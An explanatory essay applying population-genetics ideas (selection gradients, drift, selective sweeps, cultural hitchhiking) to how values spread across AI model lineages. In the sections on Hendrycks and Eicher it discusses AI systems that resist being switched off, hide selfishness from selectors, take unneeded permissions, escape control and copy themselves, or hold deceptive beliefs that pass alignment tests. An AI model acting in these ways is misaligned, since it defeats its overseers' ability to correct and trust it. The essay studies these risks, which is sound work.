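# Whether AI values are fitness-neutral or hitchhike on capabilities

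## What it means for a model's values to affect its survival

People copy, adapt and abandon AI models mostly for what the models can do and what they cost to run. But a model also tends to refuse certain requests, lean one way or another on political questions, and flatter its users or correct them. If it works as an agent with tools, it may take more access than the job requires. These tendencies are its values, meaning only what its behaviour favours, refuses or pursues across many situations. Every copy of the model has them too, so a few rounds of copying and replacement can greatly change the mix of values among the models in use without anyone choosing this.

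Evolutionary biologists call a trait fitness-neutral if it makes no difference to how fast its bearers multiply, so that chance alone decides whether it becomes common. A trait hitchhikes if it spreads because it occurs alongside another trait that selection favours. A trait is under direct selection if its own effects help or hinder its bearers. The remedy for an unwanted value depends on which of these describes it. A developer can sometimes remove a hitchhiking value without making the model any less successful. A value that itself helps a model spread will tend to come back, because developers who keep it gain an advantage over those who remove it.

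### What models pass on

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more successors than others, and successors resemble the individuals they come from. These conditions don't require DNA, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI models meet them, at least in this minimal form.

Copying happens at several levels. The most literal is copying a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. A developer runs many identical copies to serve its customers, and if it publishes the parameters, as the makers of open-weight models do, outsiders can download them and train them further into derivatives. Training data and methods are passed on more loosely. A company that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses much of the old one's data and many of its training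 methods, so the successor resembles its predecessor even though it inherits no parameters. Competitors also imitate methods, or train their own model on the outputs of someone else's, which is called distillation. A successor that replaces an older model in a popular product also starts out with that model's users, whose fees help pay for the next training run.

In animals and plants, variation comes from copying errors and the reshuffling of genes. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and Boudry and Friederich think it is unclear whether errors or deliberate changes will produce most of the variation among AI systems. So far it has come from designers, who often make large changes with some idea of what each will do.

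Fitness, for a model, is the rate at which it gains copies, use and descendants relative to other models, so a model whose users double while the market triples is less fit than average. These three measures can give different results. A closed model may have an enormous number of users but no descendants outside the company, since nobody else holds its parameters, while an open-weight model with few direct users may have thousands of descendants. A readiness to refuse requests could therefore reduce a model's fitness by one measure but not by another. A model can also spread for reasons that have little to do with its own characteristics, as when a company builds a mediocre model into office software that everyone already owns. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the extent to which success depends on an individual's own characteristics as one of the respects in which a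 process can be more or less Darwinian.

### Turning values into numbers

We can only say that a value has become more common if we can measure it. Researchers usually give many models the same prompts or tasks and compute a score for each model, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses, the share of political questions on which it takes a given side, how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects, or how often it acquires permissions it was not given.

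Capability is how well a model performs tasks, whatever it is inclined to do with that ability. It needs to be measured separately from values, and each measurement can distort the other. For example, a model that declines half the questions on a chemistry exam will get a low score even if it knows the answers. A careless analyst would then conclude that caution and competence conflict, even though the apparent conflict comes only from how the exam is scored.

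Selection can change the average behaviour of a population of models even when no model changes its own behaviour. Suppose two models have equal numbers of copies, and one refuses 80% of some class of requests while the other refuses 40%. The average copy refuses 60%. If the stricter model doubles its copies in the next round and the other stays where it is, two-thirds of the copies are strict and the average rises to 66.7%. Biologists express this change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and relative fitness is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average.

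The two-model case does not show why the strict model won. Customers may like strictness, or the strict model may write better code. Separating these explanations requires comparing many models in which strictness and capability do not always go together.

### The formula that separates the cases

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, supplied the method. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold were biologists at the University of Chicago who wanted to measure selection in the wild on several traits at once. Their technique is to regress relative fitness on all the traits together, which yields for each trait the difference it makes when the others stay fixed. Write *a* for the effect of capability on relative fitness among models with the same values, and *b* for the effect of the value among models of the same capability. Substituting these into the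 covariance gives, for perfectly inherited traits:

change in average value = *a* × (covariance of capability and value) + *b* × (variance of the value)

The first term is indirect selection, and the second is direct selection. Holsinger's lecture notes, *Selection on multiple characters* (2017), give the general version, which uses only the heritable part of the variances and covariances. If successors kept only half of every difference between their predecessors, the change would be half as large.

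If *b* and the covariance are both zero, the value is neutral, and its average changes only by drift, the accumulated effect of chance. If *b* is not zero, the value is under direct selection, whatever else affects it. If *b* is zero but the covariance is not, selection acts on capability, and the value changes because it is correlated with capability. That correlation can have two sources, and the formula gives the same result for both. Geneticists call them pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium, and *Genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding* describes both.

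Suppose a developer trains its model to write excellent code and separately trains it to dodge questions about the government. The two traits are linked because they happen to have been trained into the same lineage, and a rival can copy the coding methods without copying the dodging. Now suppose that training a model to persist with hard tasks also makes it readier to work around a permission it lacks. This is pleiotropy, in which one change affects both traits, and a rival who copies the method gets both. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers share improvements across lineages far more freely than animals share genes, and they conclude that this somewhat weakens selection. Sharing methods separates a capability from values that are merely linked to it, but not from values that the same training produces.

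Suppose that capability and some value have a correlation of 0.3 across a population of models, and that each extra standard deviation of capability adds 0.5 to a model's relative fitness. Measured in standard deviations, their covariance is also 0.3. Even if the value has no effect of its own on fitness, its average rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations per generation, where a generation is one round of release and replacement. If fresh variation kept the covariance constant, the average would rise by 1.5 standard deviations in ten generations. If the value was normally distributed at the start, only about one model in fifteen was at or above that level then.

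If customers or regulators penalise the value, so that each extra standard deviation of it lowers relative fitness by 0.15, the penalty cancels the 0.15 per generation that the value gains through its correlation with capability, and the average stops moving. Anyone who watched only the average would call the value neutral, but it would start to rise as soon as the penalty ended. A penalty of 0.10 would slow the rise to 0.05 without stopping it. The 0.15 penalty also slows capability's gain from 0.5 to 0.455 per generation, because capable models tend to have the value.

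Lande and Arnold studied a real case much like this one. After a storm on Lake Michigan, Arnold collected 94 bugs from the shore, 39 alive and 55 dead. The survivors' average thorax was only 0.06 standard deviations smaller than the whole group's. Yet among bugs alike in their other measurements, a larger thorax was a strong advantage, with an effect of +0.58. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings (the correlation was 0.71), and long wings were a disadvantage, with an effect of −0.74. The correlation with wing length therefore contributed 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53, which offset most of the thorax's advantage. The head and a plate on the back account for the rest of the difference between +0.58 and −0.06.

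A genetic correlation also doesn't have to be large to matter. Holsinger recounts a study in which Arnold compared garter snakes from coastal and inland California, which differ by about 16 vertebrae in the body and 10 in the tail. The reported genetic variances imply a correlation of only about 0.31 between the two counts, yet an estimated 49% of the difference in the tail came from selection on the body. Holsinger cautions that this figure assumes that the covariances stayed constant and that selection produced the differences, although isolated populations also drift apart by chance.

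The assumptions of stable covariances and unbiased inheritance are shakier for AI. Developers alter the covariances whenever they change how they train. An exact copy inherits the original's values perfectly, but a derivative inherits them imperfectly, and its further training may push them in a consistent direction. George Price's fuller equation adds a term for that push. Unmeasured causes can also distort the results. If cheap models happen to flatter their users more, for example, an analysis that ignores price will attribute the effect of low price to flattery. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews forty years of work with the method and notes that critics have attacked it on this question of causality. Models also come in families, so fifty derivatives of one base model provide much less evidence than fifty independent observations.

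### Who does the selecting

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that the values which spread will tend to be bad ones. He starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread faster. He expects competing companies and armies to adopt the most effective systems and hand them more and more decisions, because those that hold back will lose. He also expects the most effective systems to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, and an agent that is hard to switch off is more likely to be running next year. The forces that sustain altruism among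 animals, such as kinship and the return of favours, would do little for humans, who are not related to AI systems and may soon have little to offer them.

Put in terms of the formula, these are mainly claims about *b*. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to raise fitness even among equally capable systems.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions hold whenever reproduction is not random, including when a breeder decides which animals may mate. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody decides which individuals reproduce. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. The biological test for domestication is control over reproduction, and by that test AI systems were still domesticated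 when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines.

The disagreement is largely about how free the selectors are. Hendrycks accepts that people do the selecting, but he thinks competition dictates what they choose, so he sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich assume selectors with foresight (designers, consumers, regulators) who can act on a dislike of selfish behaviour. Their evidence is that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Flying became much safer as airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The comparison works best for harms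 that customers notice. Unlike a plane crash, a model's habit of taking more permissions than it needs may go unseen for a long time. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, observes that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide, but that customers also complain when models become so cautious that they are boring, so even attentive customers can push a value in either direction.

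Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever, selfish system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. In a properly Darwinian account, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing it and selecting against it, which they know of no good reason to expect. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves in competition with one another, blind selection would return and the result could be very dangerous.

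Their answer works well against the idea that selection would create selfishness from nothing, but it is less complete against hitchhiking. A trait that the selectors cannot see carries no penalty, so *b* is close to zero. If the trait also correlates with capability, then by the formula it will slowly build up over generations. Neither side has measured whether such correlations exist. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potatoes. Breeders who knew nothing of genes fully controlled which plants reproduced, yet some of their varieties were poisonous.

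## Random drift, and the values a winning model family carries with it

Suppose ten companies each make one AI model, and in every round each company bases its next model on one of the existing ten, picked at random. One of the ten has the harmless quirk of ending its answers with a question. In the next round two companies may pick that model, or none may, in which case the quirk disappears. The quirk may also spread by chance until every model descends from the one that first had it, and biologists then say that it has become fixed. Each of the original ten models is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones, so the quirk's chance of becoming fixed is one in ten, the same as its starting share. This can happen even if nobody likes the quirk and it comes with nothing useful.

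Geneticists use this lottery, the Wright–Fisher model, as their standard picture of drift. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most changes that accumulate in DNA and proteins over millions of years arise through drift. On his neutral theory, selection quickly removes clearly harmful mutations and helpful ones are rare, so most mutations that become fixed don't affect fitness. If each of N individuals produces new neutral variants at a rate u, then N × u appear in each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of becoming fixed. The Ns cancel, so neutral variants become fixed at the rate u whatever the population size. For AI, this would mean that the rate at which harmless quirks take over the field depends on how often each developer introduces new ones, not on how many developers there are.

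### Advantages too small to matter

Very few values will make exactly no difference to a model's success. Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, extended the theory in the early 1970s to mutations that are slightly harmful or slightly helpful, and showed that their fate depends on the size of the population. Kimura's formula for the chance of fixation shows why. Let s be a variant's advantage, so that a bearer with s = 0.02 leaves 2% more successors than the others on average. If one individual out of N has the variant, its chance of becoming fixed is approximately

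(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

| Effect of the variant | Chance of fixation, N = 10 | Chance of fixation, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fewer successors (s = −0.02) | 0.083 | practically 0 |
| No effect (s = 0) | 0.100 | 0.0001 |
| 2% more successors (s = 0.02) | 0.119 | 0.039 |

In a population of 10,000, a 2% advantage makes a variant almost 400 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and a 2% handicap leaves it almost no chance. In a population of ten, the same advantage raises the chance from 10% to about 12%, and the handicap lowers it only to about 8%. As a rule of thumb, chance decides the outcome when N × s is well below 1, and selection decides it when the product is well above 1, where N is the population size and s is the size of the advantage or handicap. In a population of ten, a variant needs an advantage of about 10% to double its chance of taking over.

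Only a few companies train the most capable base models. If N is the number of those companies, mild pressures of any kind will have little effect. Neither a slight customer preference for honest models nor a slight commercial gain from flattery will reliably make that trait universal. This also weakens the part of Hendrycks's argument that rests on small advantages. Among ten developers, a selfish trait that helps its bearers by 2% is hardly more likely to take over than a neutral one, although a trait that gave 50% more successors would have a 63% chance. Mild pressures also don't reliably remove bad values. A value that puts its developer at a slight disadvantage can become universal by luck, which leaves customers with no alternative to switch to.

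### How few parents there are

Some companies are more likely to be imitated than others. Geneticists deal with unequal chances by estimating the effective population size, the size of a population with equal chances that would lose variety at the same rate. In an equal-chances population of size N, the probability that two randomly chosen individuals differ in a neutral trait is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. Ten equal developers would lose half of their variety in about seven generations, and ten thousand would take nearly 7,000.

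In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) measures something similar for open-weight models that can process images. The effective number of parents is 1 divided by the sum of the parent models' squared shares of all derivatives. Ten parents with equal shares give 10, but if one parent has half the derivatives and nine others split the rest equally, the result is 3.6. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, one parent accounted for 28.2% of the recorded fine-tunes in which both parent and derivative were image models, and the top three accounted for 48.9%. Cebrian's listed shares give about eight effective parents. Grouping the parents by maker brings the number below five, partly because four models from Alibaba's Qwen family had another 29%.

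Drift can also happen within a single line of models. When a developer trains a new model on text that the previous model wrote, the new model sees only a sample of what the old one could have written, and that sample may lack rare material. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) both equate this process with the Wright–Fisher lottery, with pieces of training text as the individuals.

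Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, treats what a model has learned as a list of items, such as facts, skills and ways of behaving, each with its own frequency. If the developer adds m fresh human-made examples in each generation, and these are a small minority of the training data, the model line settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original variety. One example per generation preserves two-thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95%, however much model-written text surrounds them. Any particular rare item is much harder to protect. If it occurs once in 10,000 real examples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it.

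Gilestro also ran the process on trained networks. An image generator learned from handwritten digits, then was replaced fifteen times by a copy that learned from its predecessor's drawings. By the end, thirty kinds of digit had fallen to one. With 10% real digits in each round, all thirty survived. Networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the lottery predicts, because they tend to spread some probability onto items they have never seen. These experiments measured digits and skills, so it is only a reasonable guess that minority opinions would disappear from a line of models in the same way.

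### How a useful capability pulls a value along

A neutral value can spread much faster if it starts out in a model that has something people want. In 1974 the biologists John Maynard Smith and John Haigh worked out what happens to neutral variants near a favoured one on a chromosome, and named the effect hitchhiking. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* summarises their result. The spread of one favoured variant can temporarily remove much of the neutral variation around it, and the size of the affected region depends on the ratio of the recombination rate to the variant's advantage. In organisms that do not recombine, it may eliminate the variation on whole chromosomes.

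A few steps give a simple formula for the share of descendants that keep the founder's neutral traits. Suppose one base model gains a valuable capability, and let x be the share of all models that have it. x starts at x0 and grows by s·x·(1 − x) per generation. Growth is slow at first, fastest when half the models have the capability, and slow again when few are left to replace.

To find where the values of a model at the end of the sweep came from, we can trace its ancestry backwards. Let r be the chance per generation that someone combined a lineage's capability with values from another model. The trail of values leaves the founder's descendants only if that other model lacked the capability, which is true of a share 1 − x of models. The chance of leaving is therefore r(1 − x) per generation, the same term that *Selective Sweeps Under Dominance and Inbreeding* uses for chromosomes.

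While the share with the capability grows by a small amount dx, dx / (s·x·(1 − x)) generations pass. Multiplying this by r(1 − x) gives the chance of leaving during that time, and the factor (1 − x) cancels:

(r/s) × (dx/x)

Adding this up from x0 to 1 gives (r/s) × ln(1/x0). The probability of never leaving is e raised to the negative of that total, which simplifies to

share still attached = x0^(r/s)

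| Starting share of the capability | r/s = 0.01 | r/s = 0.1 | r/s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 = 0.001 (one model in a thousand) | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| x0 = 0.1 (one model in ten) | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

*Sweeps in time* gives an expression of the same form for natural populations, with a starting share that depends on population size and the strength of selection.

Models that don't inherit the founder's value take theirs from the rest of the population, so some end up with the same value anyway. Suppose 5% of models held some value before the sweep, including the founder. With x0 = 0.001 and r/s = 0.1, half of the models inherit the value from the founder and 5% of the other half get it from elsewhere, so about 53% have it after the sweep. With r/s = 0.01, about 94% have it, and with r/s = 1, the share stays at about 5%.

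For AI models, s is the extra growth per generation that a capability gives the models that have it, and r is the rate at which those models acquire values from outside the founder's family. For example, a rival might copy the training method but apply its own rules about what to refuse, or a developer might merge two models or edit one. Suppose a new reasoning method gives its models 20% more successors per generation, and 2% of the lineages with the method acquire outside values per generation. Then r/s is 0.1, and if the method started in one model out of a thousand, half of the models at the end of the sweep still have the founder's values. If the advantage were 40%, the share would rise to 71%, because the sweep would end sooner and lineages would have less time to acquire outside values. A big breakthrough should therefore carry along more unrelated values than a small one.

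The second row of the table is relevant to a field with few makers, where a capability may start in one model out of ten. Such a capability takes over much faster than one that starts in one model out of a thousand. Even when r/s is 0.1, nearly four-fifths of the final population gets its values from the founder.

### How easily values come loose

Nobody has measured r for a value and a capability together, but several studies show how strongly particular traits persist within a lineage. Cebrian reports figures for one capability, handling images. Only 0.218% of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models produced a model that could handle images, as did 0.104% of 11,594 merges. By contrast, 65.9% of the fine-tunes of image models kept the image tag. Uploaders supply the metadata, which are incomplete, but recording errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Image ability needs extra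 components and data, though. A better training recipe, which rivals can read about in a paper, should spread between lineages far more easily.

Other studies look at traits closer to values. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those people make. The experiment swapped instruction data between models, so that some shared only their pretraining and others only their instruction data. Across 30 biases, models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same instruction data. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned by outside developers.

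*Reward models* score the answers of other models during training, so they pass on their own preferences. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), existing open reward models built on Meta's Llama favour agency (roughly, achievement and competence), while those built on Google's Gemma favour communion (warmth and care for others). The base models already show the same leanings.

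Some traits persist better than others. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares an open model, Olmo-3-7B, before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The fine-tuned model was more biased overall. Its deeper biases usually kept the answer that the pretrained model had preferred, while its shallower ones were more often introduced by fine-tuning. So r may be low for an opinion that a model absorbs in pretraining and higher for a habit that its developer adds late in training.

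The value of r also depends on how a rival obtains the capability. A company that builds on a published base model keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a study of what model families get from their common ancestors, includes cultural defaults and the distribution of opinions among the inherited traits. A company that learns the method and trains from scratch may still collect much the same web text and end up with a model that has similar opinions.

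### Several winners, or two rivals

The formula assumes that the capability arises once. If several developers reach it at about the same time, it can become universal while each founder's values survive among its own descendants. Biologists call this a soft sweep. After a sweep from a single founder with no recombination, all models inherit the same values. After a sweep from four founders with equal numbers of descendants, two randomly chosen models have a 75% chance of coming from different founders. If one of the four has 70% of the descendants and the others have 10% each, the chance is 48%.

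Whether a sweep is soft depends on how quickly rivals catch up compared with how quickly the first model spreads. Cebrian found that the major open families released their first image models between about one month (Gemma) and about 26 months (GLM, a Chinese family) after their first text models, and that about 60% of image models had no recorded parent. Some of those models must have unrecorded parents, but the staggered releases make several founders look much more likely than one.

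Soft sweeps preserve only the differences that the founders had. If five companies independently build the same capability and all train their models on similar web text and user ratings, every founder will have whatever values those sources instil.

Two lineages may also have different useful capabilities that nobody can combine. Gilestro explains that without recombination, two helpful variants that appear in different individuals can never meet in one descendant, so their lineages compete until one is lost. This interference slows both lineages. A lineage with a 10% advantage spreads quickly among ordinary models, but against a rival with an 8% advantage it gains only about 2% per generation. By the fixation formula, a lead that small leaves the outcome mostly to chance when there are only a handful of developers.

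Both sets of values stay in circulation until the contest ends, when the loser's values disappear along with its capability, even if people liked them. A disadvantageous value can also win this way. If a capability gives a lineage a 10% advantage and one of its values carries a 3% disadvantage, the lineage still beats a rival with only a 5% advantage.

Developers can avoid this outcome by combining both capabilities in one model and choosing its values separately. This may be harder if the original models' values conflict. In Gilestro's merging experiments, models that had trained apart on different tasks merged well even after long separation, but models that had learned contradictory answers to the same kind of question merged badly. A model that refuses a request and one that complies contradict each other in this way, although Gilestro did not test refusals.

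### Inheritance among 1.86 million models

Most of the record of which models descend from which is on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Cebrian's figures come from a dataset that Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. It contains the metadata of all 1.86 million public models on the site and the text of about 1.25 million model cards, the documents that describe a model and its uses. They connected each derivative to its parent and treated the metadata (licence, languages, task and other tags) as a kind of DNA. Some of the resulting families are nearly 40 generations deep.

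To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues followed only fine-tunes, so that every model had at most one parent. They sampled pairs of relatives and compared the term frequencies in their metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Relatives of every kind were clearly more alike than random pairs, and similarity generally fell as the number of generations between two models grew. Unexpectedly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. The researchers infer that changes are frequent and mostly go in the same direction.

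That tendency must be strong for siblings to match each other more often than they match their parent. Take a trait with two states, such as whether a model lists any language other than English. If 15% of children switch state, parent and child match in 85% of cases, but two siblings match in only 74.5%, because sometimes one switches and the other doesn't. Siblings match more often only when more than half of the children switch. At 60%, siblings match in 52% of cases, and parent and child in 40%. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come only from how models are documented. A fine-tune's tags record its parent, so two siblings share an entry that the parent lacks, and many uploaders use software that fills in the same template. Laufer and colleagues saw the same general pattern when they compared the text of model cards, but the templates affect those too.

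They then looked at individual traits. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. Most changes went from the restrictive licences of families such as Gemma and Llama towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, sometimes apparently against the terms of the parent's licence. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounted for 84% of the changes. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted strongly towards English. Their model cards were on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". The recorded task changed in 23% of pairs.

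Laufer and colleagues call these one-way trends "drifts", which is the opposite of the word's meaning in genetics, where drift is random and has no preferred direction. The trends also don't require selection among models. If a trait changes in the same way in most children, the new version becomes common even if every model has the same number of children. The trends correspond to the extra term in Price's equation, which represents consistent change between parent and child. Laufer and colleagues attribute this change to the market and to developers' habits, such as a preference for openness that outweighs fear of legal trouble.

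None of these traits is a value. A licence records what people may do with a model, and a language tag records which languages its uploader thinks it can read, so neither indicates whether the model refuses dangerous requests or flatters its users. But the study shows that people who adapt models can push thousands of them in one direction within a few generations. If they treat values the same way, for example by routinely weakening refusals, the formula for hitchhiking will overstate how long a founder's values last. Related models may still resemble each other in ways that tags don't capture. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree from representations of how models function, without using release dates, and the tree generally matches the models' history.

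### Simulated models with harmful beliefs

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies what happens to values when people choose models by their alignment test results. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test signal, which measures how good it looks to the evaluators, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher draws the two numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and varies the correlation between them. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive. Models with higher test results leave more successors, while true value does not directly affect reproduction.

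In the simplest version, successors copy their parent's whole set of beliefs and no new beliefs appear (r is zero in the notation above). A harmful belief then spreads whenever it belongs to a set that does well on the test. When test signal and true value were uncorrelated, a quarter of the possible beliefs were deceptive, and their average share in the population after selection was 34.7% over 50 runs. When the two were perfectly correlated, there were no deceptive beliefs to select.

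A correlation of 0.8 between test results and real benefit would be excellent for most real tests. Eicher's formula for the starting share of deceptive beliefs, 1/4 − arcsin(correlation)/2π, gives about 10% at that level. Which deceptive beliefs became fixed still varied at 0.8, so even a test that tracks real benefit closely does not determine which harmful beliefs the final population will carry. Over the range of selection strengths Eicher tried, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21.4%, and stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner.

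In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. Only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, but the final deceptive share was 31.8%, which Eicher calls troubling. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the increase, because the final share counts every belief that looks good and does harm, including some from the neutral group.

Random changes to beliefs, which stand in for further training, raised average test fitness from 0.698 to 0.962 under strong selection, but stronger selection also came with slightly lower true value. Eicher then tried rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, which lowered true value when used alone. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to recognise harmful beliefs cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also reduced test fitness. Using both remedies, with random changes switched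 on, cut the share by 8.7 points without a significant loss of fitness.

The simulation contains no trained AI model. It assumes that beliefs are separate items whose effects add up, and Eicher chose the correlations. It shows that hitchhiking needs only whole-model copying and an imperfect test. Its results depend most on how closely alignment tests track real benefit, but it provides no evidence of how closely real tests do so.

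### What would count as a generation

To apply any of these formulas to real models, we would need to know what counts as a generation, how large the population is and how often values and capabilities separate. Researchers have no agreed way to measure these. Laufer and colleagues count a fine-tune of a fine-tune as a generation, Gilestro counts a round of retraining, and Eicher counts a round of testing and copying. For a company that trains its flagship from scratch, a generation might be one major release.

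*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the population as all existing models and variants, and counts changes to architecture, training data and human-feedback training as mutations. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reports 2,556,240 model records on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026. If N is that number, a 2% advantage (s = 0.02) gives an N × s of about 51,000, and selection easily outweighs chance. If N is the ten or so companies whose base models everyone else adapts, N × s is 0.2 and the same advantage hardly matters. The smaller number seems more appropriate for values that come from pretraining, since thousands of derivatives of one base model inherit them from the same pretraining run. A larger number may be right for habits that developers add during fine-tuning.

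The separation rate, r, is even less like its biological counterpart. Recombination separates neighbouring genes on a chromosome whether or not anyone wants them apart, but developers separate a value from a capability because they dislike the value. So r will be high for conspicuous values, such as a refusal to discuss a famous event, and low for values nobody has noticed. Averaging r over all values would hide the cases that matter most.

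Sweeps among models may also never finish, because a new capability can arrive when the previous one has reached, say, only 30% of the market. Summing the chance of separation only up to that point gives (x0/0.3)^(r/s). With x0 = 0.001 and r/s = 0.1, about 57% of the models that have the capability still have the founder's values, compared with 50% after a complete sweep. An interrupted sweep reaches fewer models but leaves the founder's values in a larger share of them.

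The geneticist John Gillespie used the name genetic draft for the random changes that sweeps cause in neutral traits. Under drift, a rise in a trait's share during one generation doesn't help predict the next change, but under draft the rise is likely to continue, because the sweep behind it is probably still under way. Researchers could test for this difference without settling the definitions above. They could give the most widely used models the same behavioural tests every few months and check whether changes in their values continue in the same direction. If they do, drift alone cannot explain them, though the cause could be either hitchhiking or a value that attracts users by itself.

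## Languages, religions and norms that spread with stronger societies

Archaeologists face a similar question when they find one style of pottery across half a continent. People may have copied the style because they liked it, or it may have spread along with something else they needed. Anthropologists call the second process cultural hitchhiking. For example, a farming people that raises more children than its neighbours will spread its pottery patterns over more land, even though the patterns don't improve the harvest.

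### How farmers spread their customs

In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza noticed that farming had crossed Europe from the Near East at about one kilometre a year. They explained this steady pace with an equation that biologists had devised for the spread of a favourable gene. It combines two processes: people move about at random, and a small population grows until the land is full. Together these produce a front that advances at the speed

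2 × √(D/τ)

where D measures how far people move and τ is the time a small population takes to grow 2.7-fold. If D is 7 square kilometres a year and τ is 28 years, the front moves one kilometre a year.

Ackland, Signitzer and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies*, extended this wave-of-advance model to uneven land and several peoples. The first farmers' other traits, such as their language or genes, advance with the front whether or not they have any merit. The model includes the original farmers, the hunter-gatherers already on the land, and converts, who take up farming but keep their own culture. *Boundaries between Ancient Cultures* (Cohen and Ackland, 2012) gives an equation for each people. A people's density at any place changes through movement, growth that slows as the land fills, and individuals switching groups. Hunter-gatherers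 become converts at a rate proportional to their contact with farmers of either kind. Where original farmers and converts live side by side, the smaller group gradually joins the larger.

The outcome depends on how fast hunter-gatherers take up farming compared with how fast farmers crowd them out. Converts at first grow faster than the original farmers, because they multiply like any farmers and also gain recruits. If conversion ran at 1% a year and hunter-gatherers remained plentiful, there would be as many converts as original farmers after about 70 years. But where farming feeds many times more people than hunting, the hunter-gatherers soon disappear and the supply of new converts ends. The original farmers then absorb the converts, and their language covers the whole area. If farming is only moderately better than hunting, or hunter-gatherers convert quickly, the converts win and spread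 farming without the original farmers' customs, much as recombination separates a beneficial gene from its neighbours during a genetic sweep.

Poor land also favours the converts. The front slows at a mountain range or on thin soil, which gives the people beyond it time to learn farming and grow in number. The original farmers then have no advantage over them, and their customs stop spreading. In a simulation of Europe, this produced a boundary running from southwest to northeast, separating equally capable farmers of different cultures. The simulated front moved too slowly along the Rhine and Danube, and the simulation did not reproduce the early settlement of islands and coasts. Cohen and Ackland take this as evidence that waterways, which the model left out, were important.

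A leading AI developer's models may spread more slowly in countries or languages they serve badly, as farmers may on poor land. Local developers would then have time to learn the technique and build models with their own values before the leader's models took over.

### Marriage and relearning

In the wave-of-advance model, people either keep or lose their culture as a whole. *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking* (Carrignon, Crema and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates individuals who learn each custom separately. The simulated region has room for 100 communities and starts with eight communities of locals and two of newcomers, each with 70 members. A community that reaches 100 members splits in two, and the simulation stops when the region is full. The newcomers have a technology with three parts, each of which can raise the birth rate. At the highest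 setting, their communities grow by about 1.5% a year, compared with 0.8% for the locals.

The newcomers also have five customs that affect nothing. Children learn these from a parent. Everyone marries someone from another community, and in the main version the wife always moves to her husband's. Migrants keep one custom as they learned it in childhood, but they may relearn two from people of roughly their own age and the other two from people at least 20 years older. The technology belongs to the community as a whole, which may adopt parts of it that migrants bring.

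Hitchhiking was strongest when communities could not adopt each other's technology and a custom passed only between men, who never moved. Every community with the technology then also had the newcomers' version of the custom. The association between technology and custom disappeared when the custom passed only between women who kept their childhood habits, because many local women married into the fast-growing communities early on and their customs multiplied there just as well. The association survived if the women who married in relearned the custom from older women. Relearning from women their own age preserved it less well, because they often learned from others who had married in.

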